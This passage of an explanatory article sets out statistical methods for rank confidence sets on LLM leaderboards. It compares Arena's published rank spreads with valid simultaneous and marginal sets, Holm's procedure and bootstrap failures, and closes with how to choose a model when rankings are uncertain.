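| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | {2, 3, 4} |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | {2, 3, 4} |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | {2, 3, 4, 5} |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | {4, 5} |

Jordan has the widest set, and its imprecise estimate also widens the sets of Albany, Gordon and Trenton. Albany is clearly below Linton, Gordon and Trenton, so it would certainly be last if Jordan were not in the list. Gordon and Trenton could be fourth only because Jordan might be above both of them. Similarly, a new model with few votes can add a position to the sets of established models near it on a leaderboard, even though nobody has learned anything new about those models.

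The size of a confidence set also depends on the number of competitors. Mogstad and colleagues found small sets when they ranked the 50 most populous commuting zones, but much less informative ones when they included every zone in the country. A longer list has more zones with similar values to separate and needs a higher critical value, and many of the added zones have small samples.

### One model or the whole ranking

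All the sets so far are simultaneous, meaning they have a 95% chance of being right for every model at once. Someone who cares about only one model, and chose it before seeing the results, can use a marginal set instead. A marginal set for model A uses only the gaps between A and the other models, so there are fewer chances of error and the critical value is lower.

| Number of models | One pair chosen in advance | One model against all others | All pairs |
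|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.96 | 2.35 | 2.57 |
| 45 | 1.96 | 3.10 | 3.94 |

These values assume equally precise scores with independent errors. With 45 models and a standard error of 5 points for each gap, a marginal set resolves gaps larger than 15.5 points, and a simultaneous set resolves gaps larger than 19.7. In the four-model example, the thresholds are 11.7 and 12.8 points. No gap lies between them, so both kinds of set are the same. If C scored 1488 instead of 1484, its gap to A would be 12 points, so A's marginal set would be {1, 2} and its simultaneous set would be {1, 2, 3}.

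Marginal sets are for questions about one model that would be asked whatever the leaderboard showed, such as a developer asking whether their own model is among the ten best. Simultaneous sets are for questions about the whole ranking or several models together. That is why, according to Avelar Menendez and colleagues, a decision that depends on the relative order of several models needs simultaneous sets.

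A reader who picks out a model after looking at the leaderboard also needs a simultaneous set. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, point out that marginal coverage does not guarantee valid results after such a selection, whereas simultaneous sets remain valid whichever models the reader picks. Selection matters because a model in first place is more likely than others to have had a lucky sample, and a model that seems to have made a surprising jump is more likely to have a large error. With 95% marginal sets for all 45 models, as many as two or three may be wrong on average, and a reader who looks for surprises is especially likely to find those. With 95% simultaneous sets, the chance that any of the 45 is wrong is at most 5%.

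### Testing the pairs in steps

Hypothesis tests are another way to decide which pairs count as resolved, and they can resolve a few more. Each pair has two possible claims, that $i$ is better than $j$ and that $j$ is better than $i$, so $M$ models give $K=M(M-1)$ claims. Each claim has a p-value, the probability of seeing a lead at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equal. The aim is to keep the family-wise error rate, the probability of making even one false claim, at or below 5%.

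The Bonferroni correction accepts a claim if its p-value is no larger than $0.05/K$. A procedure that Sture Holm published in 1979 starts from the same threshold but relaxes it as it goes. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the $k$-th claim in the list if

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{0.05}{K-k+1}$$

The first claim has to meet the full Bonferroni threshold, the second $0.05/(K-1)$, and so on. The procedure stops at the first claim that fails.

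The chance of accepting any false claim stays at or below 5% even though the threshold is relaxed. Suppose $K_0$ of the $K$ possible claims are false. Before the procedure accepts its first false claim, it can have accepted at most $K-K_0$ true ones, so the threshold at that point is at most $0.05/K_0$. Each false claim has at most a $0.05/K_0$ chance of having a p-value that small, and these chances add up to at most 5% across all $K_0$ false claims.

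This argument holds even when the tests are dependent, which matters because many pairs on a leaderboard share a model. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) uses the same property and counting rule to rank a prediction model's input variables by importance.

In the four-model example, the steps help if C scores 1487, 13 points below A. There are 12 possible claims, so the Bonferroni threshold is $0.05/12$, equivalent to a gap of 13.2 points, and the order of A and C is unresolved. Holm's procedure first accepts the claims that A, B and C are each better than D. Nine claims remain, so the next threshold is $0.05/9$, equivalent to a gap of 12.7 points, and the procedure also accepts that A is better than C. A's set shrinks from {1, 2, 3} to {1, 2}, and C's from {1, 2, 3} to {2, 3}.

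Mogstad and colleagues apply the same idea to the largest standardized error. After each round they remove the claims they have accepted and recalculate the critical value from the rest. The maximum over a shorter list cannot be larger, so the critical value never rises. They stop when a round produces no new claims.

The gain from Holm's steps is usually small. Only one model in a pair can have the higher score, so the procedure can accept at most half of the possible claims, and the significance threshold can at most about double. With 45 models and a standard error of 4.8 points for each gap, this lowers the required gap from 19.5 points to 18.7 at best. Bazylik and colleagues prefer Holm's procedure because its sets are never longer than Bonferroni's, but the two procedures gave almost identical results in their simulations.

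A marginal set involves a much shorter list of claims. Neuhof and Benjamini run Holm's procedure twice for each model, once on the claims that other models are better than it and once on the claims that they are worse, with an allowance of 2.5% each time. They credit this version to a 2013 report by Holm.

#### Claims in the wrong direction

Counting the models above and below a given model requires knowing which of each pair has the higher average, but some well-known tests establish only that two averages differ. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) uses Tukey's original method but rejects its stepwise versions. The stepwise versions limit the chance of calling equal institutions different, but nobody had proved that they also limit the chance of putting two different institutions in the wrong order.

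Mogstad and colleagues deal with this by treating the two directions as separate claims, as in the list above. After accepting that A is better than C, they keep the opposite claim in the list for later rounds, because a procedure that drops both claims as soon as it accepts one does not, in general, control errors of direction. They leave open whether a better procedure could use the fact that the claims come in opposite pairs.

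### When the sample is small

The simulated critical value assumes that errors in the scores are close to normal, which is reasonable with many votes but may not be with few. Bazylik and colleagues avoid this assumption for opinion polls in which each respondent chooses one party. If two parties have equal support, a respondent who chose one of them was equally likely to choose either. The p-value is the exact probability, under equal support, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed, so it is valid at any sample size. Holm's procedure and the counting rule then work as before.

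They applied this to the 234 respondents from Greater Melbourne in a 2019 Australian election survey. The exact 95% marginal set for the Greens contained only fourth place, whereas sets from large-sample approximations ran from third to seventh. The approximations worked poorly for parties that few respondents had chosen. When a simulated sample contained no supporters of either of two small parties, the calculation could divide by zero and make the critical value infinite.

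Chandra and Xie offer a more general method that also works at any sample size. They assume that the data came from the true values plus random noise, and that they can simulate noise of the same kind. For each plausible draw of noise, they work out which true values would have produced the observed data and add the ranking those values imply to the confidence set.

This method requires the distribution of the noise to be known and the true values to be distinct, though they can be very close. It also has to search many possible rankings, more than 3.6 million for ten competitors. To make the search manageable, Chandra and Xie discard rankings that reverse too many pairs in the observed order, which slightly lowers the guaranteed probability.

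Arena's main leaderboard probably has little need for either method. Every model on it has at least 1,000 votes, and the normal approximation works worst when one side almost always wins. In Neuhof and Benjamini's 45-model table, the first and last models are 236 points apart, so the last model should still beat the first about 20% of the time.

### What 95% means

As with a confidence interval for a score, the 95% describes how the procedure would perform if the votes were collected again many times. In at least 95% of those collections, every model's simultaneous set would contain its true rank. The 95% is not the probability that model B is in first, second or third place. Calculating that probability would require an assumption about how plausible each ranking was before anyone voted.

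The set also does not give probabilities for the positions inside it, so B's set of {1, 2, 3} does not mean that B is equally likely to be first, second or third.

The 95% level is a convention. Lowering it to 80% would reduce the threshold in the four-model example from 12.8 points to about 9.8, but A–B and B–C would still be unresolved. The guarantee covers only sampling error in the votes, so the standard errors have to be right and the utilities have to measure what the reader wants to know.

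Finally, the guarantee holds only for a single look at the data. Arena keeps adding votes and people check the leaderboard repeatedly, so a false result is more likely to appear at some point. If two models are equal and someone checks whether the gap between them exceeds 1.96 standard errors after each of five equal batches of votes, the chance of at least one false claim is 14%, rather than the 5% for a single check. Similarly, a company that checks the leaderboard every week and switches models the first time a rival's set shrinks to first place runs more than a 5% risk of error. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) identifies this weakness in existing rank intervals and constructs sets that remain valid however often someone checks them, but its method is for models scored on the same list of test items, not for pairwise votes.

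## The rank ranges Arena publishes, compared with valid confidence sets

Arena shows a rank spread, such as 2 to 7, beside each model's raw rank. The spread resembles a rank confidence set and is counted the same way, but Arena decides whether one model is above another by checking whether the confidence intervals of their scores overlap, instead of computing an interval for the difference between the scores.

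Let the 95% interval for model $i$'s score run from $L_i$ to $U_i$. Arena defines the two ends of the spread as

$$\text{best}_i=1+\#\{\,j:L_j>U_i\,\},\qquad \text{worst}_i=1+\#\{\,j\neq i:U_j>L_i\,\}$$

In Neuhof and Benjamini's 45-model fit, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash has an interval from 1057.9 to 1069.7. Three models have intervals entirely above that, so its best rank is fourth. Seven other models, including those three, have intervals that reach above 1057.9, so its worst rank is eighth.

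Arena describes a model's best rank as the optimistic case, where its true score is at the top of its interval and every other model's true score is at the bottom of its own. The worst rank is the opposite case. The spread from best to worst rank always contains one more position than the number of other models whose intervals overlap the model's.

### What the spread replaced

Arena introduced the rank spread in the second half of 2025. Its announcement is undated, and its changelog has no entry for the change. In the changelog on 23 July 2025, Arena still described a ranking with shared ranks and warned that wider score intervals would produce more ties. A small leaderboard published by LMArena (2025), last updated on 3 December, already has a rank-spread column.

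Arena previously ranked each model at one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. It now publishes this number as the best rank in a model's spread, along with a worst rank. The 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues defines rank the same way but uses intervals wide enough to hold for all models at once.

Publishing only the best rank favors models with few votes, because their wider intervals overlap more of the intervals above them. In a mid-November 2026 copy of Arena's text leaderboard that leaves out tied votes, the model in 13th place has about 50,000 votes and a rank spread of 8 to 25. The model in 15th place has a lower score and only 3,564 votes, and its spread is 7 to 34. The old rule would have ranked the lower-scoring model seventh and the other eighth.

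Arena now gives every model a unique raw rank and shows the uncertainty separately as a range of ranks. It credits user suggestions for the change and says the new format is easier to interpret and reflects statistical uncertainty more accurately. The format fixes the problem with small samples, because a model with few votes now gets a longer range instead of a better rank.

### How large a gap the rule requires

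Suppose two scores have independent errors and the same standard error $s$. Each interval extends $1.96s$ either side of its score, so the intervals separate only when the scores differ by more than $3.92s$. The standard error of the gap is $\sqrt2\,s$. The rule therefore requires a gap of

$$\frac{3.92\,s}{\sqrt2\,s}\approx 2.77$$

standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006. A test of one pair chosen in advance requires only 1.96 standard errors, so Arena's rule is stricter than it needs to be for that purpose. Its strictness is equivalent to a Bonferroni correction for about nine comparisons.

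But the requirement stays at 2.77 no matter how many models are on the leaderboard. The table compares it with the gaps that 95% rank confidence sets require when the scores are equally precise and their errors are independent.

| Number of models | Marginal set: one model against all others | Simultaneous sets: all pairs | Arena's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.44 | 2.73 | 2.77 |
| 13 | 2.77 | 3.31 | 2.77 |
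| 45 | 3.10 | 3.94 | 2.77 |
| 420 | 3.60 | about 4.9 | 2.77 |

Under these conditions, the spreads are valid simultaneous 95% confidence sets on leaderboards of up to five models, and valid marginal sets on leaderboards of up to 13. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 400 models.

The risk that the rule separates equal models depends mainly on how many models are nearly tied. If 45 models were exactly equal, the rule would separate at least one pair in about 77% of samples. The risk is lower on real leaderboards, because most models are too far apart to be confused. If only seven of the 45 were equal and the rest were far away, the chance of a false separation would be about 8%, slightly above the 5% that simultaneous sets allow.

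The method by Klein and co-authors also checks whether score intervals overlap, but it first widens them to allow for the number of models. Its sets are valid, but the overlap check makes them longer than necessary. Arena's rule uses the same check without widening the intervals. The check lengthens its rank ranges and the missing correction shortens them, so the two errors partly cancel, to a degree that varies between leaderboards.

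#### Unequal precision

The requirement of 2.77 standard errors is a maximum for independent scores, and it falls when one score is less precise than the other. With standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, the intervals separate at

$$1.96\times\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}$$

standard errors of the gap. If one score is four times as precise as the other, this is 2.38, and it approaches 1.96 as the difference in precision grows. The rule is therefore most lenient when it compares a new model that has few votes with an established one. Those are also the comparisons that attract the most attention after a release.

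#### The choice of reference

The width of a score interval depends on how the analyst anchors the scale, so the gap the rule requires between two models does too. If the scores are centred on a common average, the required gap is about 2.77 standard errors. If one model serves as a fixed reference, it is 3.92 standard errors between two other models but only 1.96 between the reference and any other model. The same votes could therefore produce different rank spreads, although intervals for the gaps are the same under every convention. Adding a constant to all the scores after the fit, so that an old model keeps its familiar number, does not change the widths or the rank spreads.

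### A test on 45 models

Neuhof and Benjamini compared Arena's spreads with valid sets on the same votes. They adapted Arena's own ranking code to estimate the 45 scores and their covariances, tested the gap between every pair, and ran Holm's procedure separately for each model. The results are marginal 95% sets. (In the main text of their paper, rank 1 is the worst model, but the table of Arena models puts the best model first, as here.)

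Arena's published rank range and the valid confidence set are identical for 23 of the 45 models. The valid set is wider for 21 models and narrower for one, Magistral Medium. On average, the published range covers 7.4 positions and the valid set covers 8.2.

| Raw rank | Model | Score interval | Arena's spread | Valid marginal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1120.1 to 1132.9 | 1 | 1 |
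| 2 | o3 | 1076.2 to 1089.2 | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| 8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1057.9 to 1069.7 | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| 9 | Qwen3-235B (no thinking) | 1038.5 to 1050.5 | 9–11 | 9–11 |
| 16 | Mistral Medium 3 | 1019.9 to 1031.8 | 10–20 | 10–20 |
| 20 | Gemma 3 27B | 1008.4 to 1021.9 | 14–24 | 11–24 |
| 32 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 970.7 to 983.4 | 27–32 | 25–35 |
| 33 | o3-mini | 954.3 to 968.7 | 33–35 | 33–36 |
| 41 | Llama 3.3 70B | 905.4 to 922.7 | 41–44 | 41–45 |
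| 45 | Magistral Medium | 878.5 to 902.6 | 43–45 | 44–45 |

Arena's published ranges agree with the valid confidence sets for all of the first ten models and seven of the last ten, but for only six of the 25 in between.

Holm's procedure explains this pattern, because the gap it requires shrinks as it accepts more claims. With 45 models, the first claim needs a gap of at least 3.25 standard errors. o3 is clearly better than 38 of the other models. After those claims are accepted, only six remain, and the next one requires 2.64 standard errors, slightly less than Arena's rule, which requires at most 2.77 anywhere in the table. A model in the middle of the table is clearly better than only about half as many others, so many more claims remain and Holm's requirement stays near 3.1.

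The difference is largest for Claude Sonnet 4, which has six positions in Arena's spread and eleven in the valid set. The bottom of its score interval is just above the top of o3-mini's, so Arena's rule separates the two models. Holm's procedure does not, because their gap is about 3.16 standard errors and the procedure requires about 3.18 at that step. The procedure stops at the first comparison that misses its threshold, so it also cannot separate Claude Sonnet 4 from the next two models, for which the evidence is weaker.

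#### Which positions the votes settle

Gemini 2.5 Pro is alone in first place, whichever method is used. The next seven models form a block from second to eighth, and their ranges don't overlap with those of any model outside it. Arena's spreads also put boundaries after 32nd and 40th place. The valid marginal sets keep the boundary after 40th but not the one after 32nd, because the sets for Claude Sonnet 4 and several of its neighbours cross it.

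However, a claim about how the whole table divides into blocks needs simultaneous confidence sets. The gap between the 40th and 41st models, calculated from the published intervals and ignoring covariances, is about 3.3 standard errors, short of the 3.94 that simultaneous sets require. Only the gaps after first and eighth place are large enough. The votes are therefore enough to identify the best model and the top eight, but not to divide the other 37 into separate blocks.

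Among those 37, the ranges are widest where scores are close together. Mistral Medium 3 and the ninth-placed Qwen3 model have almost equally precise scores, with intervals of about ±6 points, but Qwen3's range covers three positions and Mistral's covers eleven. MiniMax-M1, in 19th place, has a range from 11th to 24th.

### When overlapping spreads do not mean a tie

Arena tells readers to consider two models "tied if their rank spreads overlap". This treats more pairs as tied than the rule that produces the spreads, because two spreads can overlap even when the models' score intervals do not.

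Llama 3.3 70B and Magistral Medium are one such pair. Llama's score interval starts at 905.4 and Magistral's ends at 902.6, so the rule puts Llama above Magistral. But Llama's rank spread is 41 to 44 and Magistral's is 43 to 45, so they overlap at two positions and the models are tied under Arena's wording. The overlap comes from uncertainty about other models. Llama could be as low as 44th because three other models might be above it, and Magistral could be as high as 43rd because two models that are not clearly better than it might be below it.

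The cautious reading happens to be reasonable here. The gap is 23.6 points, or about 3.1 standard errors, which is enough to rank two models chosen in advance but not enough when all 45 models are compared simultaneously.

The result for the pair also depends on which model's marginal set is being calculated. Llama's set includes last place because its lead over Magistral falls short of the initial requirement of 3.25 standard errors. Magistral's set starts at 44th because Holm's procedure has already accepted 40 other models as better than Magistral by the time it reaches Llama, and the requirement has dropped below 2.5. The two results are consistent because each marginal set has a guarantee only for its own model. The lower requirement also explains why Magistral's valid set is shorter than its spread. The procedure then places Mistral Small 3.1 above Magistral with a gap of 2.4 standard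 errors, although their score intervals overlap.

Arena's wording treats some other pairs as tied even though their scores clearly differ. For example, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash count as tied because their rank spreads, 2 to 7 and 4 to 8, overlap. But their scores are 18.9 points apart, or about 4.2 standard errors, which is enough to tell which model ranks higher even in a comparison of all 45 models.

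Of the 990 pairs of models in the table, 143 have overlapping score intervals, but 231 have overlapping spreads. By Arena's wording, 88 pairs are therefore tied even though its own rule separates them. For comparing two particular models, their scores and intervals are more useful than the spreads, which describe how many places each model could move. An interval for the gap between the two scores is better still.

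### Why resampling the ranks fails

A simpler way to get a range for a rank might be to randomly resample the votes many times, rank the models each time, and keep the middle 95% of each model's ranks. This is the bootstrap applied to ranks. Mogstad and colleagues note that the OECD has used this kind of procedure to report a "range of ranks" for countries in its PISA school tests.

The method fails when several competitors are nearly tied. Suppose ten models are exactly equal and their scores are equally precise. In a typical sample, the highest score will by chance be about 1.5 standard errors above the common true value, and the lowest about 1.5 below. In a new sample, the model that ranked first would have a 10% chance of ranking last.

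The bootstrap cannot reproduce this because it resamples the collected votes and so treats the accidental gaps between the models as real. In the resamples, the leader falls below the lowest-scoring model only about 1.5% of the time. It comes last even less often, because it must also fall below the other eight, so last place lies outside the middle 95% of its ranks. More votes do not help, because the accidental gaps and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate.

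The method works for two equal models, because the range leaves out one of the two positions only when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens in 5% of samples. Mogstad and colleagues show that this error rate is no longer guaranteed with more than two models. They also mention a 2009 method by Xie and co-authors that combines resampling with a smoothed version of the rank, but it requires delicate choices about how much to smooth.

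Neuhof and Benjamini measured the failure in a simulation with 10 or 30 models, each with 10 or 200 measurements. In some versions they created ties by replacing a share of the true scores with their average. A tied model's true rank was then all the positions its group occupied, and a range had to include every one of them. They drew 500 samples for each combination of settings and aimed for coverage of 90%, 95% or 98%.

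| Method | Average coverage without ties | Average coverage with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of the ranks | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Holm's procedure on the gaps | 99.9% | 98.4% |

Without ties, the bootstrap covered the true ranks often enough and gave narrower ranges than Holm's procedure. With ties, it missed about a third of the true ranks. The number of models affected coverage far more than the amount of data did. At the 95% level, with ties and no correlation between models, increasing the number of measurements from 10 to 200 raised the bootstrap's coverage from about 71% to 77% for ten models, but barely changed it from 57% for 30 models.

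These averages depend on how many ties the simulation contained, and exact ties are probably rare among real models. But near-ties cause the same problem when the true gaps are small compared with the standard errors, as they are for much of Arena's leaderboard.

Arena's rank spreads do not have this flaw, because Arena has never computed them by resampling ranks. Arena used to bootstrap its score intervals, which was sound. When it switched to a direct formula in July 2025, it found that the two methods gave very similar intervals.

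### The leaderboard in November 2026

A copy of Arena's overall text leaderboard from mid-November 2026 shows which current models the rank spreads separate. The model names come from the list Arena (2026) published on 18 November.

| Raw rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
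| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |

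According to the spreads, Carbon, Argon or Meta's Muse Wonder could be in first place. The score intervals of the two Gemini models are entirely above those of every model from fourth place down. But the spreads of the fourth- to eighth-placed models include third place, as do those of both Gemini models, so all five are tied with both Gemini models under Arena's wording. The spreads of models from ninth place down do not overlap with those of the top two.

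When about 420 models are compared simultaneously, two models must be about 4.9 standard errors apart to establish which is better. Based on the rounded figures, Argon's lead over every model from fifth to tenth place meets that threshold. Its lead over fourth-placed Claude Opus 5.5 is about 3.8 standard errors, so the order of those two is unresolved.

Carbon, ranked first, leads Claude Fable 5 by 22 points, and Argon, ranked second, leads it by 18. Carbon has a fifth as many votes as Argon, so its lead is less certain, at about 4.0 standard errors compared with Argon's 5.5. Argon's lead meets the simultaneous standard for placing it above Claude Fable 5, but Carbon's does not.

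The top of the table was also still changing. By 18 November a third Gemini 4 model, Neon, had entered third with 1,518 points. Arena (2026) listed 427 models on 22 November, and its overview page showed Carbon 7 points above second place, without an interval or a rank spread. At the precision in the table above, a 7-point lead over Argon is about 1.2 standard errors. That is too small to determine which of the two ranks higher, even if this were the only comparison and had been chosen in advance.

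The ranges are much wider further down the leaderboard. In the Arena version that leaves out tied votes, the models from 32nd to 50th place are within 9 points of one another. A Z.ai model in 40th place has about 40,000 votes and a score interval of 5 points either side, yet its rank range runs from 25th to 53rd. Kimi K3.1 Pro, in 24th place with about 3,000 votes, has a range from 9th to 48th. Correcting for the number of models would probably widen both ranges.

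## What an unresolved order means for choosing a model

Models that Arena calls "tied", such as Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have an unresolved order and are not necessarily equally good. Votes can never prove exact equality, because a confidence interval for the difference between two models always contains values other than zero. They can show that the difference is too small to matter, but only if the interval is narrow enough.

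If the interval for A's lead over B runs from −2 to +3 points, the order is unresolved, but most users could treat the models as interchangeable because even at the top of the interval A would win only 50.4% of the time. If the interval runs from −60 to +80 points, the order is also unresolved, but A's true win rate could be anywhere from 41% to 61%. An interval this wide reflects a lack of data and gives almost no evidence about whether the models are similar. In a direct contest between the two models, about 95 votes would produce the wide interval, while the narrow one would take about 74,000.

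*What Comes Next?* (2026) tests combinations of language, image and speech models on continuing stories. Its top two combinations score 7.7491 and 7.7295, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.0110 to 0.0504. Because this interval includes zero, the order of the two is unresolved, but the paper does not call them equivalent. It also does not group adjacent combinations with unresolved differences into tied tiers.

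*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares the number of questions in a test with the number needed to separate each pair of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed questions, had too few for 11 of 40 pairs. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, had too few for four of the nine pairs of neighbours in its top ten. This standard is stricter than requiring an interval that excludes zero, because it also requires 80% power.

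### Testing against a margin

Judging a difference too small to matter requires choosing a threshold, which statisticians call an indifference margin, written $\delta$. A user with a margin of 10 points regards any win rate between 48.6% and 51.4% as even.

Neuhof and Benjamini build the margin into the test. Instead of asking whether model $i$ is better than model $j$ at all, they ask whether it is better by more than $\delta$. With simultaneous intervals, the answer is yes if

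$$S_i-S_j>\delta+c\,\sigma_{ij}$$

In the earlier four-model example, a margin of 10 points raises the required gap from 12.8 points to 22.8. A's 16-point lead over C is now too small to rank A above C, so A, B and C all have the rank set {1, 2, 3}, while D is still last. The wider sets still contain the true ranks at least 95% of the time, because a model whose true lead is more than 10 points also has a true lead of more than zero.

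Neuhof and Benjamini tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with 15 models and 100 wordings of each prompt. They counted every answer as a separate observation, which gave 570,000 observations per model. Even models with very similar accuracy then had rank sets containing a single position, but adding a margin of 2 percentage points made the sets overlap. Neuhof and Benjamini caution that counting every answer separately understates the uncertainty, but larger standard errors would only widen the sets further.

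The margin has to be based on what the user needs rather than on the gaps on the leaderboard. Neuhof and Benjamini allow the analyst to choose a margin from the data only by setting aside part of the data, or part of the 5% error allowance, for that choice.

Failing this test does not show that a difference is small, since a pair with very few votes would fail it too. To show that two models are practically equal, the whole interval has to lie inside the margin. With a margin of 10 points, the possible results look like this:

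| Interval for A's lead | Better model | Is the difference larger than 10 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to +3 | unresolved | no |
| −60 to +80 | unresolved | unknown |
| +3 to +8 | A | no |
| +4 to +25 | A | unknown |
| +14 to +31 | A | yes |

The interval from +3 to +8 shows that A is better, but by too little to matter to this user. Such results become more common as votes accumulate, because enough votes can resolve even a 1-point lead.

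The interval for the score difference between o3 and ChatGPT-4o, −8 to +11 points, is slightly too wide to show practical equality at a margin of 10 points. It is narrow enough at a margin of 15 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 52.2%, provided that someone chose this pair before seeing the results.

### Why the leader is partly lucky

Readers who choose the model with the highest score are usually relying on a score that is too high, because luck helps a model come first. This happens even though each model's score is about right on average. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

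*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that luck added 0.9 percentage points to the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks. Two of the 173 models tied for that score, 79.2%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

The estimate comes from a version of the bootstrap that draws fewer tasks than the test contains, here about 268 of the 500. Smaller resamples are noisier, so accidental gaps between models matter less than in an ordinary bootstrap. Xu and colleagues then checked the correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average error in the leader's score fell from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73.

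The same resamples gave the two SWE-bench leaders 30.5% and 29.0% chances of coming first, and the third model a 26.4% chance. These figures are less reliable than the score correction. The theory behind them assumes that each resample is a tiny fraction of the data, but these resamples used 268 of the 500 tasks, which makes the noise only 37% larger than in an ordinary bootstrap. The figures also describe how often a model would come first in a new sample, not the probability that it is the best model.

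The size of the bias in the top model's score depends on how many other models are close to it. In the earlier example of ten equal models, the bias was about 1.5 standard errors. A model that is far ahead, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the 45 models, would have come first even without luck, so its score has almost no bias of this kind. Testing several versions privately before a release adds another round of selection.

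The leader's own confidence interval doesn't solve the problem. With ten equal models and independent errors, a 95% interval misses the true score of a model chosen in advance in 5% of samples, but misses that of whichever model ranks first in 22%. With 45 equal models, it misses the leader's true score in 68% of samples. Even a correct interval for the leader's score doesn't show whether another model is better.

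### Candidates for first place

A list of the models that could be best is more useful than a single winner. A model stays on the list unless the data show that another model is better. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) defines its candidate sets this way, and adds that being in the same set does not show that models are equivalent.

With simultaneous 95% rank sets, the candidates for best model are the models whose sets include first place. In at least 95% of samples, every set contains its model's true rank, so the best model is among the candidates.

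The list can be shorter if it only needs to include the best model. It leaves that model out only when another appears clearly better, so comparisons among the other models don't matter. Shanti Gupta used this idea in a 1956 thesis. For equally precise scores, the critical value is 2.06 with four models and 2.85 with 45, compared with 2.57 and 3.94 when comparing all pairs.

The saving has a drawback when models are exactly tied for first. Mogstad and colleagues show that Gupta's method then only guarantees to include at least one of the tied models, while their own method guarantees to include all of them. Their method starts with the critical value for all pairs of models and lowers that value as it eliminates models.

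On Arena's mid-November 2026 leaderboard, which has about 420 models, Gupta's critical value would be about 3.4. Among the ten leading models, the candidates are Carbon, Argon and Muse Wonder, the same three that Arena's spreads allow in first place. Muse Wonder remains a candidate because it trails Argon by only about 2.8 standard errors. Gupta's method excludes Claude Opus 5.5, although the all-pairs comparison could not separate it from Argon. The published figures are rounded, so exact figures could change that exclusion.

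#### How often the reported winner is the best

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares reported winners with candidate sets. Its main results concern accuracy benchmarks, where models answer fixed questions, and use data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. When the prompts were resampled, the reported winner was truly the best model only 0–58% of the time, depending on the task. Candidate sets included the best model at least 95% of the time but contained 8 to 35 models.

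In the paper's simulation of Chatbot Arena, the winner of a ranking based on pairwise votes was unstable in the same way. The percentages and set sizes for accuracy benchmarks do not apply to Arena, where both depend on the number of votes and the gaps between the top models. Among the 45 Arena models, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only candidate for first place.

A low success rate is also little guide to how much worse the reported winner is than the best model. If 30 models are almost equal, the reported winner will usually not be the best, but it may be nearly as good. *The Leaderboard Lottery* counts how often the winner is wrong, but a buyer also needs to know the size of the gap in quality.

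#### Candidates for the top k

The same approach works for a list of the top $k$ models. A model stays on the list unless the data show that at least $k$ others are better. In the four-model example, only A and B are candidates for first place. For the top two, C is also a candidate because only A is clearly better than it. D is excluded because A, B and C are all clearly better than it.

The list of candidates for the top $k$ can be much longer than $k$. In Mogstad and colleagues' example of five commuting zones, Linton is the only candidate for first place, but four of the five zones are candidates for the top two.

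Mogstad and colleagues also offer a more direct method, which gave smaller sets than this one in their simulations. It generally requires searching every group of $k-1$ competitors for the largest critical value, and for the top ten of 420 models there are about $10^{18}$ such groups. The search is unnecessary if the scores are equally precise with independent errors, or if $k$ is 1.

A list of candidates is meant to include every model that belongs in the top $k$, so it may also include many that do not. Someone who wants only models that are certain to qualify needs a list of those whose worst possible rank is $k$ or better. In the four-model example, that list for the top two contains only A.

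### Choosing when the order is unresolved

Avelar Menendez and colleagues argue that treating a ranking as certain leads to overconfident choices and unnecessary switching between models. They suggest that cost, speed or robustness may be a better basis for choosing than rank when rank sets are too wide to be informative, as they found for long prompts.

The main objection is that someone who has to choose a model cannot leave the choice unresolved. If two models cost the same and are otherwise alike, choosing the one with the higher score is at least as good as tossing a coin, and usually better. Health economists have had the same argument about medical treatments, and *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) is a standard reference for the view that significance tests should not decide which treatment to choose. According to *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness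 studies*, the rule is to choose the treatment with the highest average net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. The paper adds that a significance test guards against claiming a difference between equal treatments, a mistake that does not matter when choosing between them.

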